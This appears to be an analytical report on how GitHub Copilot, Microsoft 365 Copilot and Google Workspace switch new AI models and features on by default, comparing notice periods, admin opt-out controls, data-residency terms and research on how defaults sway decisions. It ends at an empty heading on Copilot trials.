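At the end of July 2026, GitHub reversed its approach to models by giving companies a new policy, Default availability for released models, which it enabled by default. According to GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, the policy had no effect for the first 28 days. From 26 August, it would apply to any model that an administrator had not explicitly configured. GitHub phased the change in until 1 September, so customers got it on different days.

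A model is unconfigured for an enterprise if administrators have not added it to the list on their models page, and for an organisation if the enterprise has made it optional and the organisation's owner has neither enabled nor disabled it. Every new model starts out unconfigured, according to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*. Because the policy is enabled by default, a company whose administrators do nothing gets each eligible model as soon as GitHub fully releases it. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) reported that companies had received Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way by mid-October.

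Since the change, each model has had one of four states, which GitHub lists in GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*.

| State | What it means | If the company changes its default |
|---|---|---|
| **Enabled** | An administrator turned this model on | Model stays on |
| **Disabled** | An administrator turned this model off | Model stays off |
| **Delegate to enterprise teams/apps or organizations** | The model follows a team's or organisation's setting | Depends on that setting |
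| **Delegate to default policy** | The model follows the company's default | Model changes at once |

The last label suggests that somebody delegated the decision, but GitHub applied it to every model that nobody had decided on. Anyone who opens the page a year later will find it hard to tell whether the decision was delegated deliberately or overlooked.

A company can refuse by disabling the whole policy or individual models. Only existing models can be disabled individually, so a company that wants to approve each future model has to disable the policy, which creates continuing work. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, GitHub is retiring ten models between 16 November and 18 December 2026, and their replacements switch on by default. A company that disabled the policy must approve the replacements itself, or its developers will have fewer models to choose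 from once the old ones are retired.

### The same rule for features

GitHub extended the approach to features on 22 October, after announcing the change on 24 September. The new policy was again enabled by default. Digital Matters and Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* both quote GitHub's documentation: "If you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

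This went further than the August change, because a new model mostly does the same job as the old one, while a new feature can change what Copilot does and what it can access. The policy covers Copilot code review, which comments on proposed code changes, and MCP servers in Copilot. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an AI assistant to outside tools and data. Convective, a consultancy that sets up such tools for clients, considers MCP the most far-reaching setting and would never leave it to a default.

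The policy also covers the fully released features on a page called Features & clients. GitHub showed administrators a banner with the number of unconfigured policies. Digital Matters found that neither the announcement nor the documentation listed every item on that page, so administrators had to go through it to find out which settings would change.

Administrators could set the policy to Enabled, Disabled or "Let organizations decide". Convective points out that under the last option, any settings an organisation hasn't configured follow that organisation's default. An enterprise that delegates the decision without telling the organisations' owners may therefore get the same result as if it had chosen Enabled.

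At least one GitHub feature still stays off when its setting is left "Unconfigured". Copilot can build a searchable index of code stored outside GitHub. Developers who get Copilot through several organisations can use this feature only if every one of those organisations has explicitly enabled it. GitHub states in its documentation that for this feature "Unconfigured behaves as disabled". An administrator therefore cannot assume that "Unconfigured" means the same thing for every setting on the page.

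### What GitHub leaves off

Some models and features stay off regardless of the company's default. Previews need an administrator's approval, and the administrator's choice carries over when GitHub fully releases the feature. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also stay off, including DeepSeek and Kimi K2.7. Models that GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover, such as Claude Fable 5, stay off too. Companies that have restricted Copilot to models meeting data-residency or US government security requirements keep those restrictions.

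GitHub was still applying the retention exclusion in November. Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention, so when GitHub (2026) added the model, it let each company's administrators decide whether to turn it on.

On 28 August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot Chat on its website, Copilot Chat in its mobile app and the Copilot cloud agent into one product, no earlier than 28 September. The merged product would be on by default, and GitHub would keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. That would include any customer details that a developer pasted into a chat. A company could opt out only by giving up Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

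Cornelißen (2026) argued in *Copilot-Umbau* that companies should include the longer retention period in their data-deletion plans. Cornelißen also noted that GitHub had announced the change under the harmless-sounding heading "policies and billing". A privacy officer might well have skipped an announcement with that heading.

The same announcement raised the default effort level of Copilot's code reviews from Lite to Balanced. A company that had left the setting alone because it was happy with Lite would move to Balanced unless it explicitly selected Lite first. GitHub cannot distinguish that company from one that never opened the settings page. The software vendor Hyrax expected the more thorough reviews to use up credits faster. The change would also take effect four weeks after promotional allowances expired and the monthly credits for each Copilot Business user fell from 3,000 to 1,900.

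### Anthropic's models in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft has used the same method to add model suppliers, which can move a customer's data onto another company's systems. When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's models in Copilot, in September 2025, customers had to opt in. Microsoft's customer agreements, data-residency commitments, service levels and copyright protection did not cover the use of those models, according to the Microsoft documentation quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025).

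Microsoft changed both the terms and the default three months later. *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* (2025), a Microsoft Message Center notice of 8 December, gave customers 30 days before the models switched from opt-in to on by default, under Microsoft's own terms, on 7 January 2026. From that date, Microsoft's copyright commitment also applied to the models in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

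An administrator can refuse by disabling Anthropic on the admin centre's page for AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors. Users may then lose some features, because Microsoft warns that some work only with Anthropic's models.

According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), Microsoft probably left the models off in the EU, EFTA and the UK because Anthropic processed the data outside the EU Data Boundary. The boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

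Customers in these regions that had already opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again under Microsoft's. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* objected that companies had made and recorded a decision that then "evaporated with nobody looking". In this case, losing the earlier choice left the models off, which is safer for data but may have surprised the people using them.

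The regional exception has since narrowed. In April 2026 Microsoft gave EU, EFTA and UK tenants a separate setting for Copilot in office applications. In a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft told administrators that, subject to Anthropic's capacity, Claude would be on in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May unless they changed the setting. Claude would process the data outside the boundary, although Microsoft said it would store no customer data there.

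According to the notices, a French company that never opened the page would have Claude off in January, on in two applications in May, and on throughout Copilot after the 9 December switch.

Microsoft's documentation casts some doubt on the middle step. Microsoft also wrote that Anthropic's models are unavailable to any tenant that has not enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor, so the applications setting would seem to have no effect on its own. For tenants created before 25 March 2026, Microsoft referred administrators to the Message Center instead of stating the default. Everywan noticed the conflict and did not conclude that customers' documents were already leaving Europe. An administrator would have had to check the tenant itself to find out.

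Microsoft's deadline for bringing EU and EFTA customers' Claude requests inside the boundary falls three weeks after the December switch. The boundary also has exceptions unrelated to Anthropic. At busy times, a setting called flex routing lets Copilot process European customers' data in places such as the United States, Canada or Australia. Wortell, a Dutch IT company, reports that it is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026, the date that also determines the default for Claude in office applications. Companies that signed up after that date therefore started with looser settings than earlier customers, without either group having chosen them. According to Everywan, customers that have bought Microsoft's Multi-Geo option, which stores data in several regions, are outside the boundary altogether.

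The Claude models that Microsoft leaves off everywhere include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Everywan's summary, if an administrator enables them, Anthropic keeps most prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or for up to two years if its safety systems flag a possible breach of its rules. It can keep the scores from those systems for up to seven years. It does not train models on the retained data without express permission.

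Both vendors have therefore declined to switch on models whose suppliers keep data outside the vendor's usual terms. This protects customers only while the terms stay the same. A new agreement can quickly bring a supplier under those terms, as happened with Microsoft and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's models on OpenAI's servers

Copilot already used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft ran them on its own systems through a service called Azure OpenAI. In July 2026 Microsoft added a second option, in which OpenAI runs the model. Microsoft (2026) published its notice of the change on 9 July, the day the setting began to appear in the admin centre. The setting was initially off, but on 24 July Microsoft would switch it on for eligible customers that had done nothing.

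Administrators who did not want the feature had to select "No users" within those 15 days. The setting could be off simply because Microsoft had not yet turned it on, so an administrator who saw that it was off and left it alone would still have had the feature switched on.

Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, confirmed that the models came on for eligible commercial customers on 24 July. He added that it was not clear how users would tell them apart from the versions Microsoft runs. If users cannot tell, an employer cannot sensibly ask them to avoid one version, so the administrator has to decide.

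The next table compares the terms for each route as of early December 2026.

| | OpenAI models run by Microsoft | OpenAI models run by OpenAI | Claude, with Anthropic as subprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's terms and data protection agreement** | Apply | Apply, with exceptions that Microsoft discloses | Apply |
| **EU Data Boundary** | Included | Included, with exceptions | Outside; due to move in by the end of 2026 |
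| **Processing in the customer's own country** | Where Microsoft offers it | No commitment | No commitment |
| **US government cloud** | Separate terms | Not available | Not available |

ChangePilot lists several security standards and audits that cover Microsoft's own service but not the one OpenAI runs, including HITRUST, which is common in healthcare, and PCI DSS, which applies to payment cards. A hospital or retailer that approved Copilot partly because of those certifications would need to review that decision. Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* explains that data may also leave the customer's region, even though Microsoft's contract still applies.

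Customers lose less by refusing OpenAI-run models than by refusing Anthropic's. The first OpenAI-run model, GPT-5.6, is also available on Microsoft's systems, so the main advantage of the OpenAI-run version is speed. However, Microsoft warns that some Copilot features may not work without the OpenAI-run version.

### The Copilot app, SharePoint and Fabric

Microsoft has installed software by default as well as switching it on. Microsoft (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that have its desktop office applications. It paused the installation in March 2026 and resumed it in mid-June, aiming to finish by mid-July. Administrators can opt out, and the installation does not apply to customers in the European Economic Area. Microsoft advised administrators to tell staff beforehand "to avoid surprises".

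Installing the app also makes Copilot Chat visible to users. Since 28 January 2026, administrators can no longer hide it by unpinning it inside the app. Customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland lost that option in July 2025.

According to Microsoft, administrators who want to remove access altogether must use separate controls for pinning, the Copilot app, Teams and the Edge browser. Blocking the app for everyone also blocks it for staff with paid Copilot licences, so a company that wants those staff to keep access has to maintain a group for them. Microsoft does not support blocking Chat at the network level and warns that doing so may break other applications.

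In SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and internal websites, Copilot moved from opt-in to opt-out in mid-June 2026 while still in preview, whereas GitHub leaves previews off. The SharePoint change applies only to people with paid Copilot licences, who get a button on SharePoint pages that opens a chat. Depending on their permissions, they can use the chat to ask questions, reorganise document libraries or build new sites.

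The setting behind this had the value "NoSites", which Microsoft planned to change to "AllSites". Administrators who wanted to keep "NoSites" faced the same problem as with OpenAI, because the setting already had that value. In Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*, the engineer Tobias Asböck recommended setting "NoSites" again so that the system would register a deliberate choice. He also advised checking after the rollout, writing, "I would also not trust the Microsoft rollout".

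Microsoft made this workaround official for Fabric, its data analytics platform. Customers buy computing power for Fabric in units called capacities, and a tenant setting controls whether the people who manage those capacities may designate them for Copilot. Microsoft's *Tenant setting update* (2026), a notice of 13 January, announced that the setting would switch on by default from 12 February. Administrators who wanted to keep it off had to turn it on and then immediately off.

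Microsoft said this "signals that your organization plans to enable Copilot capacities later", which doesn't fit an organization that is refusing the feature. The system could probably detect a change to the setting but not a decision to leave it alone. The practical effect was small because no existing capacity changed, but the procedure would be hard to guess without reading the whole notice.

### How much notice customers get

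The notice periods below run from the vendor's announcement, or the appearance of the setting, to the date of the switch.

| Change | Notice in days | Default afterwards | Regional exception | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic models in Copilot**, 7 January 2026 | 30 | On | Off in the EU, EFTA and UK | Disable Anthropic as a subprocessor |
| **Fabric Copilot capacity setting**, 12 February | 30 | On | None stated | Turn the setting on, then off |
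| **Anthropic models in Excel and PowerPoint**, 4 May | About 31 | On | Applied only in the EU, EFTA and UK | Turn off the applications setting |
| **Copilot app installation**, resumed mid-June | Nine months from first notice | Installed | Not in the European Economic Area | Opt out of the installation |
| **Copilot in SharePoint**, from mid-June | No exact date | On for Copilot licence holders | None stated | Set "NoSites" again |
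| **OpenAI-run models in Copilot**, 24 July | 15 | On | None for Europe | Select "No users" |
| **GitHub Copilot models**, 26 August | 28 | On | None stated | Disable the policy or each model |
| **Merged GitHub Copilot**, from 28 September | 31 | On | None stated | Opt out and lose web and mobile access |
| **GitHub Copilot features**, 22 October | 28 | On | None stated | Disable the policy or each feature |
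| **Anthropic models in Europe**, 9 December | At least 25 | On | Covers the EU, EFTA and UK | Record a refusal beforehand |

A month's notice is enough for a settings check but tight for a privacy review that needs several people. Everywan recommends that companies name one person to spend an hour a month reading the notices. Someone who read them on the first of each month would have had 21 days before GitHub's October change, 11 before the Fabric change and six before Anthropic's models were switched on in January. They would have learned of the OpenAI change on 1 August, eight days after it happened. With only fifteen days' notice, someone needs to check every week.

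The nine months' notice for the Copilot app was also less generous than it looks, because Microsoft revised it five times, including on 2, 4 and 15 June, as the rollout was about to begin. An administrator who read the notice only in September 2025 would not have known the final dates.

Such revisions also make it hard to establish afterwards what a customer knew, because the Message Center shows only the current version of each notice. An independent archive keeps older versions and recorded that Microsoft changed the OpenAI notice on 14 July, with ten days left. A company that may have to explain why it accepted a change should save its own copy of the notice.

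Vendors also publish notices in different places for different readers. GitHub announces models in its changelog, a running list of product updates, and directs customers there. Microsoft writes to administrators through the Message Center and offers a separate subscription for changes to its list of subprocessors. The people most likely to use a right to object to a new subprocessor work in legal or privacy teams and may not have access to the Message Center.

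Redress Compliance's *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026* reports that many legal and privacy teams learned about the Anthropic change only during routine reviews, but gives no figures. It also wrongly says that Microsoft announced the change only by updating its terms. Microsoft sent a Message Center notice 30 days in advance, though legal and privacy teams could still have missed the change if an administrator received the notice and nobody forwarded it.

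If a reseller or IT provider runs the tenant, the client can refuse a feature only if the provider reads the notice and asks the client in time. The documentation shows how Microsoft and GitHub designed their systems to work in all these cases, but it contains no data on how many administrators opened a notice.

### The vendors' reasons and the objections

GitHub argues mainly from convenience. It says that with the model policy on, users benefit "without the need for administrator intervention", and companies with stricter requirements get a single control for opting out. In February, GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026) made a similar argument for giving individual subscribers immediate access to new models, saying this would reduce friction. The argument suits individuals better, because they decide whether to use a new model and bear the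 consequences themselves. In a company, the developer gains the model, but someone else is responsible for where the code was sent.

Microsoft gives similar reasons. It said the Anthropic change would widen the choice of models, the OpenAI change would give quicker access to new ones, and automatic installation would make Copilot easier to find. These are real benefits for customers who want them, but they don't explain why Microsoft gave half as much notice for OpenAI's models as for Anthropic's.

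The critics mostly object to features being switched on without anyone deciding to do so, not to the products themselves. Convective calls a default that turns itself on "a change nobody reviewed". Hyrax's *GitHub Copilot's August 26 Deadline* (2026) describes companies as accepting defaults "by omission". Both firms have something to sell to worried administrators, but GitHub's own documentation confirms that a feature is enabled if administrators do nothing.

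Everywan is more moderate. It thinks customers are better off with Anthropic covered by Microsoft's contract than outside it, and it does not recommend turning the models off, since staff would lose features. It criticizes companies where nobody can say what the settings are, and warns that each change "arrives through the vendor's channel, not yours". On this view the customer is partly responsible, which seems fair for a large company with a compliance team but harsher on a 20-person firm that bought an office suite for email.

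GitHub has partly accepted the objection. When it began enforcing the model policy in August, it said it was considering removing the "Delegate to default policy" state, so that every policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". It then launched the features policy in October with the same enabled default, and in November it still relied on that default to introduce replacement models.

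If GitHub requires a choice, some administrators will probably click Enabled without reviewing anything, to clear the prompt. Others will find that a feature they need stays off until someone responds. But a company that is happy with its existing settings could say so without having to turn something on to refuse it.

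## Google Workspace and other suites: which controls administrators are given

Google lists eight AI controls for Workspace subscribers. Each covers some of the AI features, and users, not administrators, control one of them. None lets a company refuse all future models or all future features, whereas GitHub Copilot has a policy for each. A Workspace administrator has to work out which control covers a given feature, whether the company's plan includes that control, and whether staff can reverse the setting.

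### Where the switches are

Administrators can turn off the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, for everyone or for some departments. People open the app at gemini.google.com or on a phone or computer. According to Google, turning it off "has no effect on other AI features in Google Workspace services". Google treats the app as a separate service, like Gmail and Drive, whereas the button that drafts an email is part of Gmail. Because both carry the name Gemini, an administrator could easily turn off the app and assume that the other AI features are off too.

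The Gemini app's switch also covers the Gemini program for Mac computers and Gemini in Chrome, a browser assistant that can answer questions about open tabs. Gemini in Chrome is on by default unless an administrator has already disabled either the Gemini app or a separate Chrome setting.

A different page controls Gemini inside the office applications. It has one switch each for Gmail, Calendar, Meet, Chat and Workspace Studio (Google's tool for building automated workflows). A sixth switch covers Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Forms, Drawings and Vids, so a company cannot keep Gemini in Sheets and remove it from Docs. All six are on by default, and only some plans include them.

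Then there are the smart features, which Google divides into three settings that work independently:

- Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet let those applications use their own data. They provide the inbox tabs that separate promotions from personal mail, suggested text, suggested replies, and cards summarising deliveries or travel.
- Smart features in Google Workspace let the applications use each other's data. They put flight bookings from Gmail into Calendar, personalise search in Drive, and let people ask Gemini to summarise or draft.
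- Smart features in other Google products share Workspace content with services such as Maps and Wallet, although most of Google's examples apply only to personal accounts.

A person can use Gemini in the office applications only if smart features are on, even where the administrator has allowed it. The summaries at the top of long email threads require both of the first two settings. As Alamo points out, Google offers no switch for the summaries alone, so a person who turns them off loses many other features too. Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* warns that these include spelling and grammar correction, which many people would not think of as AI.

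The name Smart Compose can also mislead, because the control for this text-suggestion feature depends on the app. In Gmail, it is one of the smart features. In Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drawings, it has its own administrator switch, which is on by default, according to Google's *Turn Smart Compose on or off for users*.

Administrators have two main controls over Gemini's note-taking in Google Meet. One sets whether people can use it at all, and the other sets whether notes start automatically. Google's *Upcoming changes to automatic note-taking* explains that if an administrator sets automatic notes to "Off", users can still turn them back on for themselves. To ban automatic notes, the administrator has to use the first control.

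An administrator's ban on AI note-taking may apply only to meetings the company organises. Google bases permission on the organiser, so if the organiser has note-taking enabled, anyone in the meeting can start it. A law firm that blocks AI notes could presumably still find them running on a call arranged by a client.

### The hidden off switches of 2025

When Google moved Gemini into the base plans in January 2025, many administrators couldn't find a way to turn it off. Schoon reported in *Most Google Workspace admins can't disable Gemini without talking to support* that, according to Google's help page, the switches were available only on two Enterprise plans, and that some Enterprise customers couldn't see them either. But Google's support staff could make the menu appear, even for customers on cheaper plans.

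Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support* is a first-hand account by an administrator who wanted Gemini out of her Gmail. She contacted support, who told her to refresh the page. When she did, switches for Gmail, Drive and Docs, and Meet had appeared. The exchange took less than three minutes.

The speed of the fix suggests that the cheaper plans could support the switches and that Google had decided not to show them. The outcome also depended on knowing to ask, since an administrator who trusted the help page would have concluded that the company had no choice.

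Google has since widened access, but not to the Business plans. In March 2025, its page listed only Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. A year later, it also listed several education products and an add-on called AI Ultra Access, which the July 2026 version no longer includes. None of the three versions lists Business Starter, Standard or Plus, and the current page does not mention contacting support.

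In its announcement of the Gmail change of November 2026, Google told administrators that they could disable Gemini in Gmail and linked to this same help page. The owner of a small firm on a Business plan who followed the link would have found instructions for a switch that the plan doesn't include.

Schools and universities received the features in the same way. The University of Puget Sound tells staff on its *Google Workspace* page that the AI tools appear "whether or not an institution specifically requested them", and explains how to turn off smart features in their own accounts. This guidance is reasonable, but it leaves several hundred people to decide individually.

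### Three grades of control

Google's release notes usually include separate instructions for administrators and users. Comparing them shows how much control administrators have over each feature. For some features, administrators can choose a setting and lock it. For others, they can only set a default that users may change, or Google provides no control.

| Date | Feature | Default | What the administrator can do |
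|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | Writing help in Docs based on linked sources | On | Nothing specific to the feature |
| **26 January 2026** | Who receives meeting notes | Invited guests inside the organisation | Set and lock |
| **15 September 2026** | Connectors to outside business software | On | Set and lock |
| **29 September 2026** | Automatic notes in meetings of three or more | On for Business Standard and Plus, off for Enterprise | Set a starting value |
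| **10 November 2026** | Gmail summaries and drafting | On in most of the world | Lock on some plans, set a starting value on others |

With the January change, administrators could choose whether notes went to every invited guest, only to guests inside the organisation, or only to the host and co-hosts. But Google (2026) also let hosts change that choice during a meeting, and left this permission on by default. Administrators who wanted to enforce their choice therefore also had to turn the permission off.

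The connectors let Gemini work with seven outside products, including Salesforce, HubSpot and the accounting software QuickBooks. Administrators can decide which ones to allow, and for which departments or groups. The controls are detailed, but Google (2026) announced the connectors on the day they became available, already switched on. Google told users to start "once enabled by an admin", although administrators did not need to enable them.

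Google handled automatic meeting notes in almost the opposite way, giving administrators plenty of time to choose a setting but letting any employee override it. Google (2026) announced the notes on 16 July and said users would see no change before 21 September. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026) gives the start date as 29 September, 75 days after the announcement. That is more than twice the month's notice that Microsoft and GitHub tended to give.

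Longer notice therefore did not mean stronger control. A company that wanted neither feature could block the connectors completely, but only after staff had access to them. It had all summer to prepare for the notes, but could impose a binding rule only if it noticed the separate control that bans AI notes altogether.

Google did not explain why it turned automatic notes on for the two Business plans and left them off for Enterprise, though it may be because large customers complain more about unexpected changes. The notes started by themselves at the organisations least likely to have someone reviewing settings. According to Digital Matters, the change probably reached charities on discounted editions, where staff, volunteers and board members often share one tenant. A board discussing an employee's dismissal has particular reason to care whether a summary is being written.

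The Gmail features fall into two grades of control, depending on the customer's edition. Enterprise Standard customers can turn Gemini off in Gmail and lock that setting. Business Standard customers can only change the default for smart features, which each employee can reverse. The feature and the risk to a client's confidential email are the same in both editions.

Google's release notes regularly include the sentence "There is no admin control for this feature." In October 2025, Google used it for a tool that lets people tell Gemini to draw only on the sources linked in a document. Google used it in the same batch of notes for emoji reactions on encrypted files, which anyone is unlikely to want to control. The lack of a control isn't necessarily alarming, and restricting Gemini to sources that a writer has chosen may well make its answers more reliable.

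The sentence also means less than it seems to. An Enterprise administrator can turn off Gemini in Docs, which also removes the tool. Similarly, Google added Nano Banana 2, an image generator, to the Gemini app in early 2026 without a control of its own, but an administrator can remove it by turning off the app. In both cases, the administrator cannot turn off the one feature and keep the rest. Business plans have no switch for Gemini in Docs, so their administrators have only the smart features default to rely on.

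Google doesn't turn on every AI feature by default. It set public links to Gemini chats to stay off until an administrator enables them, presumably because anyone with such a link can read the whole conversation. It turned on the connection between the Gemini app and Google Classroom, its service for schools, only for education customers.

Other new features follow settings that administrators chose for older ones. When Google let staff share their Gemini chats with named people, it switched the feature on and applied each organisation's existing rules for sharing Drive files. Staff who can share files outside the company can therefore share chats outside it too. An administrator may have set those rules years ago with contracts and spreadsheets in mind, but a chat can reveal things that a finished document leaves out, such as the employee's worries.

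### Price, refusal and training in other suites

Turning off Gemini doesn't change the bill, so a customer might look for a plan without it. Google leaves generative AI out of what it calls custom editions, such as one for workers without desks, but these restrict use or functionality, so they are not equivalent to an ordinary plan at a lower price.

Microsoft and GitHub divide price and control differently.

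| | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 | GitHub Copilot Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is AI in the base price?** | Yes | Copilot Chat is; the full Copilot costs extra | No, the customer buys Copilot separately |
| **Is it on at first?** | Yes, but smart features start off in Europe and Japan | Copilot Chat is | Most fully released models and features are |
| **Who can refuse for everyone?** | Administrators, on some plans | Administrators, through several controls | Enterprise administrators |
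| **Does refusing cut the bill?** | No | Only by dropping paid Copilot licences | Only by dropping Copilot |

GitHub gives administrators the firmest control of the three, although its defaults have changed quickly. Microsoft's controls are scattered but, like GitHub's, they bind users. Users can override Google's default for smart features, which at least helps employees who don't want Google's software using their mail when their employer does.

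Google promises that it will not use a Workspace customer's content to train AI models outside that customer's domain without permission, and that people will not review what staff type into the Gemini app. Google limits the promise for the app to the work editions it lists, so an employee who pastes a client's letter into Gemini through a personal account may not be covered.

Turning off the smart features does not change Google's promise about training. Both concern what Google does with email, so an employee could easily turn off the features believing that this stops Google from training on their messages.

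Other vendors have chosen different defaults. In 2024 Slack, the workplace messaging service, used customers' messages and files to train the models behind its search results and its channel and emoji suggestions, though it said it did not train generative AI on them. Customers had to email Slack to opt out, so an administrator could have checked every settings page without finding the option, as with Google's hidden switches. After customers protested about new wording in its terms of service, Zoom promised in August 2023 not to train AI models on their audio, video or chat.

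A promise about training does not determine where data goes. Google did not make the Gemini app follow customers' rules on keeping data in the EU or the United States until 2026, and it offers processing within the region on only a few plans. When it connected the app to Classroom, it warned that data from that connection might leave the customer's chosen region. A school that had accepted the app because of its regional controls would have needed to check whether they still applied.

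### Keeping AI away from email

If an accountancy firm wants to keep AI from reading or writing its clients' email, the settings it needs depend on its subscription plan.

| Switch | What turning it off stops | Enterprise Standard | Business Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini in Gmail** | Drafting, thread summaries and the side panel | Administrator can lock | Not included |
| **Gemini in the other applications** | Questions about email asked from Docs, Drive or Chat | Administrator can lock | Not included |
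| **Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet** | Suggested text and replies, summary cards, inbox tabs | Users can reverse | Users can reverse |
| **Smart features in Google Workspace** | Gemini's help across the applications | Users can reverse | Users can reverse |
| **Gemini app** | The chatbot, its desktop programs and Gemini in Chrome | Administrator can lock | Administrator can lock |
| **Workspace Studio** | Automated workflows that use Gemini | Administrator can lock | Administrator can lock |

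Administrators are most likely to miss the second row, because Gemini in one application can still answer questions about data in another. In June 2026 Google made this easier for email by letting people add threads as sources when they question Gemini in Drive, according to Google's *Gmail as a source in Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026). A firm that uses the application switches to prevent this also has to give up Gemini in its documents and spreadsheets, where it may have had no objection to using Gemini.

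The administrator could instead use the separate setting that stops Gemini from searching Gmail, but would need to test whether Gemini can still read an open email, as it can with an open Drive file.

The Gemini app has its own connection to Gmail. Google's *Turn Workspace apps in Gemini on or off (Beta)* said that this connection would be on by default once fully released, by the end of April 2025. A firm could turn it off and keep the chatbot for other work. Turning off the whole Gemini app is safer, because Gemini in Chrome can use whatever is in an open tab, which for an accountant is often the inbox, and the Mac program can view any window that a person shares with it.

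If the firm has also bought Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for building and running AI agents, administrators have another setting to manage. Google's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users* describes this setting and how the product can connect independently to Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

The list also changes. In October, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that two more features were reaching Workspace customers, for English speakers in the United States. One of them, Gmail Live, answers spoken questions by searching several email threads. A US firm that had finished its checks in September would have had to find out whether its existing switches covered this too.

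On Enterprise Standard, the firm has blocked Gemini in email, but any employee can turn smart features back on and get suggested sentences and replies. Google also keeps certain smart features outside the main settings, each with its own switch. The firm has lost Gemini in Docs and Sheets too, and its staff have lost their inbox tabs, and perhaps spelling correction, until they turn smart features back on.

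On Business Standard, the administrator can turn off the chatbot and the automated workflows, but not the drafting and summaries inside Gmail. Those stay off only if no employee turns on smart features. To ban AI in email, the firm would therefore have to give staff a written instruction and check from time to time that they follow it. With 50 staff, it would still pay $700 a month. It could ask Google's support team for the missing switches, as administrators did in 2025, or pay for a plan that includes them.

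A firm in London would start with smart features off, which is the setting the Ohio firm wants. But the London firm's employees could turn them on just as easily, so it would need the same written rule.

In both cities, the firm cannot control what happens to a message once it is sent. If a client's company uses Gemini, the client can have Gemini summarise the accountant's email when it arrives, under settings the accountant cannot see.

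## Trials, usage figures and surveys: what staff do when AI is provided

Vendor documentation does not show how many administrators change a default, or whether staff use a feature that arrives switched on. Researchers have studied defaults in areas such as pensions, but in that research people choose for themselves. Employers have run large trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but they mostly gave licences to selected people, often with training.

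### Defaults in personal decisions

In 2001 Brigitte Madrian, an economist, and Dennis Shea, a benefits executive, published a study of a US company that had started to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, though they could still leave it. They compared people hired after the change with people hired before it, who had to sign up themselves. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports 86% participation with automatic enrolment and 50% without. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* reports that participation among new hires more than doubled, perhaps because it uses a different comparison group. The effect was large by either figure, although employees had the same options before and after the change.

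Most of the new employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investments, although hardly anyone chose that combination unprompted. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that, after a few years, automatic enrolment could leave total savings lower than under a plan that made people decide. Similarly, an administrator who is happy to have an AI feature may also leave its data access and sharing settings at their defaults, including some they would have changed if they had set up the feature themselves.

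White also describes an experiment on organ donation. When the default was not to donate, 42% of participants agreed to donate, and when the default was to donate, 82% did. When participants had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% agreed. So most participants were willing to donate, and the opt-in default had kept many of them from agreeing. Nobody knows whether administrators required to make a choice about AI would respond more like the opt-in group or the opt-out group. GitHub considered requiring an explicit choice for every policy, which might have provided an answer, but it did not go ahead.

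Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies covering 73,675 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a choice between two options, that is roughly equivalent to 63% of people choosing an option when it is the default and 37% choosing it when the other option is the default.

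Results varied widely around the average. Most of the studies found that people favoured the default, but several found no clear effect and two found the opposite. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. The effect was also stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, or felt that switching meant giving up something they already had. White notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

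### From one employee to a whole tenant

Administrators may well take Microsoft's default as Microsoft's advice, and once staff have a feature, turning it off means taking it away from them. Both would make administrators more likely to keep the default. They would probably be less likely to keep it if they thought it mainly served the vendor's revenue, as happened when resellers objected to metered billing.

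The pension study is a weaker guide to other parts of the decision. Each employee in it made one choice about their own money, whereas an administrator may be choosing for thousands of people, answers to an employer and can ask a lawyer or a security specialist. These differences should weaken the default's effect when a feature looks risky. But the administrator also manages hundreds of other settings and, as in the formal model of defaults, can have good reason to review none of them. The pension study's 86% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of administrators who will leave an AI feature on.

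A pension default also works without further effort, because the money leaves the employee's pay every month. Some AI features, such as Gmail's thread summaries and Google's automatic meeting notes, likewise appear without anyone asking for them. A chat assistant does nothing until somebody types a question, so turning it on by default gives people access but doesn't make them use it.

### Trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

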